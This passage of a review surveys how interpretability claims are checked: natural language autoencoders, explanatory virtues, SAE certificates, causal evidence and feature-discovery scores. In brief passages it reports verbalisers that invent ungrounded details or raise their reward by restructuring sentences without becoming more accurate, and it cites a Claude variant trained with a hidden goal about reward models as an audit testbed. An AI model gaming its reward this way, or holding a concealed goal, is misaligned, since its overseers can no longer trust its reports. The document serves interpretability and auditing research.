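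NLAs for real language models have shown little sign of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLA texts, shuffled the passages and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. In Denamganaï's experiment, rewording by an outside model typically moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description. These tests would expose a code that depended on exact wording. They are less suited to detecting the kind Dingeto found, in which the false claim itself carries the information, because a false claim such as "the coat is red" keeps its meaning when translated into French.

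Dingeto audited a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B and found that only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded, although the reconstructions were good. He considers this a lower bound, because his method detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. Even so, the reconstructions stayed good after paraphrase but collapsed when he masked the content words, which suggests that they depended on the general subject and very little on any particular detail. He attributes the ungrounded claims mainly to the activations, which lacked most of the details. If so, the verbaliser was adding invented details to a correct summary, and these did not lower its score.

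### Whether better training answers the objection

One remedy is to reward true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reported doing this for Qwen3-8B. They gave the verbaliser activations from many layers and earlier tokens, then added a short final stage of training that rewarded claims a language model judged the text to support and penalised those it judged the text to contradict. This made the claims substantially more accurate, but training longer with the same reward made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. Because the judge could check claims only against the text, the reward improved the part of a description that identifies a state and left claims about what the state does unchecked.

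One of their evaluations comes closer to testing those claims. Qwen answered 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, Bazzani and Mossing removed the misleading square to see whether the answer changed. A judge then had to decide from the NLA's text whether the square had influenced the answer. The judge couldn't tell this from a summary of the conversation, since the misleading square is there whether or not Qwen relied on it.

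Scores on this test rose during the first 100 steps of training, but neither more training nor the improved design raised them further. Two other scores, on naming a plausible method for a maths problem and on dating a passage of prose, fell after step 100 while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may replace information useful to an auditor with information that improves the reconstruction more. They also think the activations may contain little information about influence. They cite a finding that several methods, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

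They also found that Qwen was usually better at judging the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essayist from NLA texts than from the original writing. So NLA texts can bring out information that a model holds but doesn't report when asked, though this information is about what a state contains rather than what it does.

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims. Its scores rose because it restructured its sentences, and a separate audit found no more grounded claims than before. He had more success training the model under study, adding small components that kept chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial texts, new NLAs then stated these facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small real model, 44% to 46% of the stated words were true, compared with 6% without the change.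 But this method alters the model that researchers want to explain, and it works only for facts chosen in advance. Dingeto acknowledges that the method shows what an activation stores, not what the model uses. Changing the activation barely affected the model's behaviour.

None of these improvements rewards a correct account of what a state does, so none meets Šekrst and Geld's objection. Their proposed check uses the existing reconstructor. Researchers edit the interpretive clause, and if the reconstruction changes, they steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the edited clause predicts. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the clause remains unverified. One could presumably turn this check into a training signal by rewarding the verbaliser for predictions that come true. The verbaliser may have some of what it needs to make these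 predictions, since a state's effects depend on the layers after it, and the verbaliser began with a copy of those layers. But rebuilding the activation doesn't require the verbaliser to use them to predict the state's effects.

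## How interpretability claims are assessed

Steering a model can support one claim in an NLA's text while leaving another untested, so a single verdict on the whole text would mean little. A single verdict would also mean little for a dictionary that reproduces a model's behaviour. Researchers have proposed several standards for judging claims about networks, and such a dictionary does well on some and badly on others.

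### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

Philosophers of science have long asked how to choose between theories that all fit the evidence. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine their answers into a list of explanatory virtues, qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. The list draws on four sources:

- Bayesians judge a theory by how probable it was beforehand and how probable it makes the observations.
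- Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. A fruitful theory succeeds with observations that nobody had when they proposed it.
- David Deutsch accepts Karl Popper's demand for testable predictions and adds that an explanation should be hard to vary. A Greek myth blames winter on Demeter's grief when her daughter visits the underworld. It predicts one winter a year, but so would the same story about other gods. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis has no such spare parts.
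- Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that explanations must appeal to general laws, such as the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define many of the virtues mathematically. If E is an account and x₁ to xₙ are the observations, then

accuracy = P(x₁, …, xₙ | E)

co-explanation = log₂ [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

An account's accuracy is the probability it assigns to all the observations together. Co-explanation compares this with the probability they would have if the account treated them as independent. Unification is the average co-explanation over the results expected if the account were true.

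Suppose two fair coins both land heads. On the account that they always match, each coin has a probability of 0.5 of landing heads, and the probability that both do is also 0.5. If the coins were independent, that probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The co-explanation is therefore log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. Two tails would also give 1 bit, and the account rules out any other result, so its unification is 1 bit too. An account that states only that both coins land heads is more accurate, because it gives the result a probability of 1. But it also gives each coin a probability of 1 of landing heads, so its co-explanation is log₂(1/1) = 0. The formula distinguishes a connection between facts from a list of them, but it gives the same score whatever the reason for the connection, whether someone glued the coins together or a magician is controlling them.

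An account is hard to vary if no small edit improves the score

log₂(accuracy) − k

where k measures the account's complexity. If it takes 10 bits to state that the coins match, this account scores −1 − 10 = −11. Adding that they land heads raises the accuracy to 1 but takes another bit, so the score is 0 − 11 = −11 and nothing has improved. An extra clause about the weather would only lower it.

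### Grades for four methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess four methods by the virtues each tends to reward. Clustering, the simplest of the four, sorts inputs or activations into groups and uses a typical member of each group to represent the rest.

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Testable, and simpler with fewer clusters | Gives no causal steps and is often inaccurate |
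| Sparse autoencoders | Testable on new data, and one dictionary serves every activation at a layer | Easy to vary, and some features may not matter to the output |
| Causal circuit analysis | Gives causal steps and tests them by intervention | Seldom connects circuits for related tasks or appeals to general laws |
| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity together, and usually need a causal account | Nobody knows how to apply them to much larger models |

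The complaint about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) applies directly to a dictionary that reproduces a model's behaviour. If some of its features have little effect on later layers, a researcher could change the strengths of those features almost freely without making the account of the model's behaviour worse. Researchers also enlarge dictionaries or allow more active features without a clear reason, much as astronomers could add circles to Ptolemy's system.

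Ayonrinde and Jaburi also grade the complete record of a network's arithmetic. It gets full marks for accuracy, precision and testability, but fails on unification and on the three virtues they consider most important: simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A rotated copy of the whole network is harder to dismiss because it scores well on their formula for fruitfulness, though it still fails on simplicity. The formula measures the probability that an account assigns to new observations, and a copy predicts the network's output for every new input with certainty.

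### Whether anyone can compute the virtues

The formulas are difficult to apply to real networks. They require a probability for each observation, which a labelled dictionary doesn't provide. Someone would have to add a statistical model of how the features occur together, and the score would depend on which model they chose. Complexity is also hard to measure. One measure that Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow is the length of the shortest program that can generate the account, but no general procedure can compute that length. They acknowledge that choosing a measure of simplicity for interpretability is an open problem.

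Co-explanation is also about 0 for accounts that leave nothing to chance, even those that unify. The rotation account of the network that learned clock arithmetic is the standard example of a unifying account, but it and a table of the 12,769 sums both score about 0, because each gives every one of the network's answers a probability of almost 1. The rotation account would score higher if it left the five frequencies unspecified, because seeing some of the network's outputs would then help to predict others. Co-explanation therefore does not capture what unificationists wanted, since leaving out information about the network can raise an account's score.

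Ayonrinde and Jaburi graded the methods with a three-level rubric rather than the formulas, so the grades are informed judgements about what each method encourages. The rubric is still useful as a list of questions to ask about an account, and it shows why one high score shouldn't be enough to accept one. Conspiracy theories, they point out, connect a great many facts and fail mainly because they are so complicated.

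### Certifying that a dictionary preserves behaviour

Accuracy is easier to measure than the other virtues, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn one form of it into a guarantee. They replace the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstructions and calculate an upper limit on the original model's average loss on new text:

original loss ≤ loss with reconstructions + average change in loss + Δη + margin for sampling

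Here η is the share of inputs that need a feature outside a pool collected beforehand, and Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses. The certificate counts as informative if the limit is lower than the loss from assigning every token the same probability.

For Llama-3-8B, guessing would give a loss of 16.97 bits per token. At layer 30, with 10,000 test sequences, the four terms were about 6.21, 0.92, 0.05 and 0.75 bits, which add up to a limit of about 7.9 bits. More test data could not have made the certificate informative at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, because the first three terms alone exceeded 16.97 bits. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer made little difference. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only a fixed number of the strongest features on each input, but some of the SAEs may have been trained to select features differently. The failures in Llama's early layers might therefore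 be partly due to how the test selected features.

Passing the certificate is only weak evidence in favor of an SAE. The certificate could become informative even at layer 20, where the reconstruction changed the model's most likely next token 64% of the time. Certifying the model doesn't require an SAE, since the model's own loss was about 5.3 bits and testing it directly gave a limit of 5.5 bits. The certificate is useful only as a measure of how much predictive ability survives the reconstruction, and a rotation of the activations would beat every SAE on that measure. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly say that the certificate does not cover what individual features mean or what they cause.

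### Matching claims to causal evidence

Claims about causes need other evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, where two things occur together. The next is intervention, where changing one thing changes another on average. The top is the counterfactual, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

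The main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations shows only that the two are associated. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations affect refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that researchers have found the only refusal mechanism, because other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour.

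Joshi and colleagues rank the usual evidence for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a low training loss and good label scores, at the lowest level of evidence. To single out one dictionary, researchers must also assume something about the data, for example that the concepts vary separately. If sentiment and topic always changed together in the training text, an SAE could recover only a mixture of the two.

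The ladder of causation fits neural networks imperfectly, because researchers can directly test counterfactuals about a network's activations. A doctor can't go back and give the same patient a different treatment, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. It is much harder to show that a component is necessary or that no other mechanism would produce the same behavior, since this means ruling out alternatives that researchers may not have thought of.

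Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers. They found that 53.5% used language that could suggest more than the method had established, as when researchers ablate some components and then write about "the circuit". This figure is uncertain because language models did most of the classifying, and when seven models repeated it, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. Excluding cases that rested only on conventional wording lowered the original figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues also apply their standard inconsistently, putting "encodes" on the top rung in their instructions for classifying claims but on the lowest in their checklist for other researchers. They stress that the study measures how readers might interpret the wording and does not show that the findings are wrong.

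*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines papers' assumptions rather than their wording. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu selected had a section stating what must be true for the evidence to support the causal claim. Two people then examined 30 papers and again found no such section, although some of their other counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, and to explain how the evidence is meant to establish it and under what assumptions. They also want researchers to test at least one assumption and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. For a dictionary, researchers would have to state that reconstruction and ablation results support a claim about the network's own parts only if rival dictionaries would have failed the same tests.

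### What feature-discovery scores identify

The difference between association and intervention matters in practice because researchers often rank features by how closely their activity follows some behaviour, then add or remove the highest-ranked ones to change that behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such rankings generally can't determine the effect of adding or removing those features.

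Suppose an activation has two entries, which are equal on every ordinary prompt, and the output copies the second. A probe that reads the first entry will predict the output perfectly. From the probe, one would expect raising this entry by 1 to raise the output by 1, but the output doesn't change. A network whose output copied the first entry instead would behave identically on every ordinary prompt, so no statistic computed from those prompts could distinguish the two networks. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't show which one it is, but testing them with a magnet will.

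Researchers who have the weights can do better by calculating the gradient, which records how fast the output changes as each entry of the activation changes. If d is the planned change to the activation and g the gradient, the predicted effect is the average over prompts of

d₁g₁ + d₂g₂ + … + dₙgₙ

In the example, g is (0, 1) and d is (1, 0), so the predicted effect is correctly 0.

Guo and colleagues compared predictions from gradients and probes on GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model. For features chosen by a discovery score, the effect calculated from the gradient was typically 3% to 5% of the effect implied by the probe. When they removed single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change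 for features that were inactive there, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong.

One of the prompts Guo and colleagues used was "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a discovery score ranked first hardly changed that probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. The example also shows that a feature associated with an answer can make that answer less likely.

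The gradient reliably predicts the effect of changing a feature only when the change is moderate. When features were steered at five times their maximum observed activity, most predictions were wrong by more than half the size of the actual effect. A gradient effect can also be calculated for any direction, including a random one, so a correct prediction shows what changing the feature will do but doesn't show that the dictionary has found one of the network's natural parts.

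### The missing benchmark

The researcher Zach Furman argues that bad ideas often survive in interpretability because the field has no public test of whether an account of a network is right. People who build more capable models can try many ideas on weak evidence, since a benchmark such as ImageNet soon exposes the ones that don't work. Furman says that saliency maps (which highlight the influential parts of an input), sparse autoencoders and studies of single neurons each attracted great enthusiasm before follow-up work found serious problems. He wants researchers to ask, before they publish, how they might be fooling themselves and which test would reveal it.

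Testing methods on networks whose mechanisms researchers already know is a better candidate for the missing score than success at predicting a network's behaviour, on which an exact copy would win. Suitable networks include InterpBench, a set of small transformers trained to carry out known algorithms, Olah's absolute-value network, and the version of Claude with a hidden goal about reward models. Furman thinks such tests are valuable but can't play the role that benchmarks play elsewhere. A method that succeeds on a network built to contain a tidy algorithm may fail on one that learned from ordinary text, whose mechanisms nobody already knows. Known networks are therefore more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them, since there is little reason to trust a method on other networks if it can't find a mechanism someone deliberately put there.

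### From recovering a state to explaining an ability

Without a single score, researchers have to match the evidence to the claim. The claims below run from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The state can be recovered | Low reconstruction error on new text, including outside the dominant directions | Whether the lost part matters to the output |
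| The output can be preserved | Close agreement when reconstructions replace activations, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Whether the features match the network's own parts |
| The feature tracks a concept | Activity that follows the concept on new text and not its usual companions, and does so better than a random encoder's features | Whether later layers use the feature |
| The feature affects the output | Changes of normal size that alter the output more than matched random directions do | Whether the feature is necessary, and what it contributes to |
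| The network uses this algorithm | Correct advance predictions for many swaps between inputs, where rival algorithms predict something else | Why training produced the algorithm |
| This is why it generalises | Success in predicting where the ability holds and fails, loss of the ability when the mechanism is disabled, and evidence from training | Whether other networks generalise for the same reason |

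### A feature that makes a model answer in French

Suppose researchers claim that a certain dictionary feature makes a model answer in French. The dictionary's reconstruction score is almost irrelevant to this claim because it is an average over all the test text. If French replies make up 0.1% of that text, the dictionary could lose everything that leads the model to choose French and the score would hardly change.

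The researchers would first need to find out what the feature tracks. It might respond to French in the prompt, to a request for French, or to French words that the model has already written. They could compare English prompts that ask for a French reply with French prompts that ask for an English one, and measure the feature's activation just before the reply begins. If it becomes active only after the first French word, it can't be why the model produced that word.

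To show that the feature affects the language of the reply, the researchers would add it on prompts that normally get English replies, at a strength it reaches in ordinary use, and count the French replies. They would also add random directions of the same size to measure how much any disturbance changes the language. Then they would remove the feature on prompts that normally get French replies. If the model still answers in French, the feature can produce French replies but isn't necessary for them. The Turkish example suggests that removing it could even make French more likely. If the tests succeed, the researchers could claim that adding the feature at this strength raised the share of French replies on these prompts by a stated amount. Saying that the feature "makes the model answer in French" would also suggest that it is the usual cause.

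Researchers might claim that a model's algorithm works out the requested language separately from the content of the answer and then combines the two. Suppose they ask the model in English for the opposite of "hot" in French and, in a separate run, for the opposite of "big" in German. It should answer "froid" in the first run and "klein" in the second. If they are right about the algorithm and copy only the features for the requested language from the second run into the first, the model should now answer "kalt", the German for "cold", which neither prompt would normally produce. There would be no reason to expect this from a feature that merely favoured French words. The prediction would have to succeed for many words and languages, since a few pairs could work by luck.

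A further question is why the model also answers in French when someone asks it to in Polish, if nearly all its training instructions were in English. Requests in every language may activate the same features for the reply language. If so, the swap should work in Polish without adjustment, and disabling those features should do as much damage on Polish prompts as on English ones. Saved copies of the model from different stages of training would provide another test. If the model could already follow Polish requests for French before it had the shared features, those features can't explain how it first became able to.
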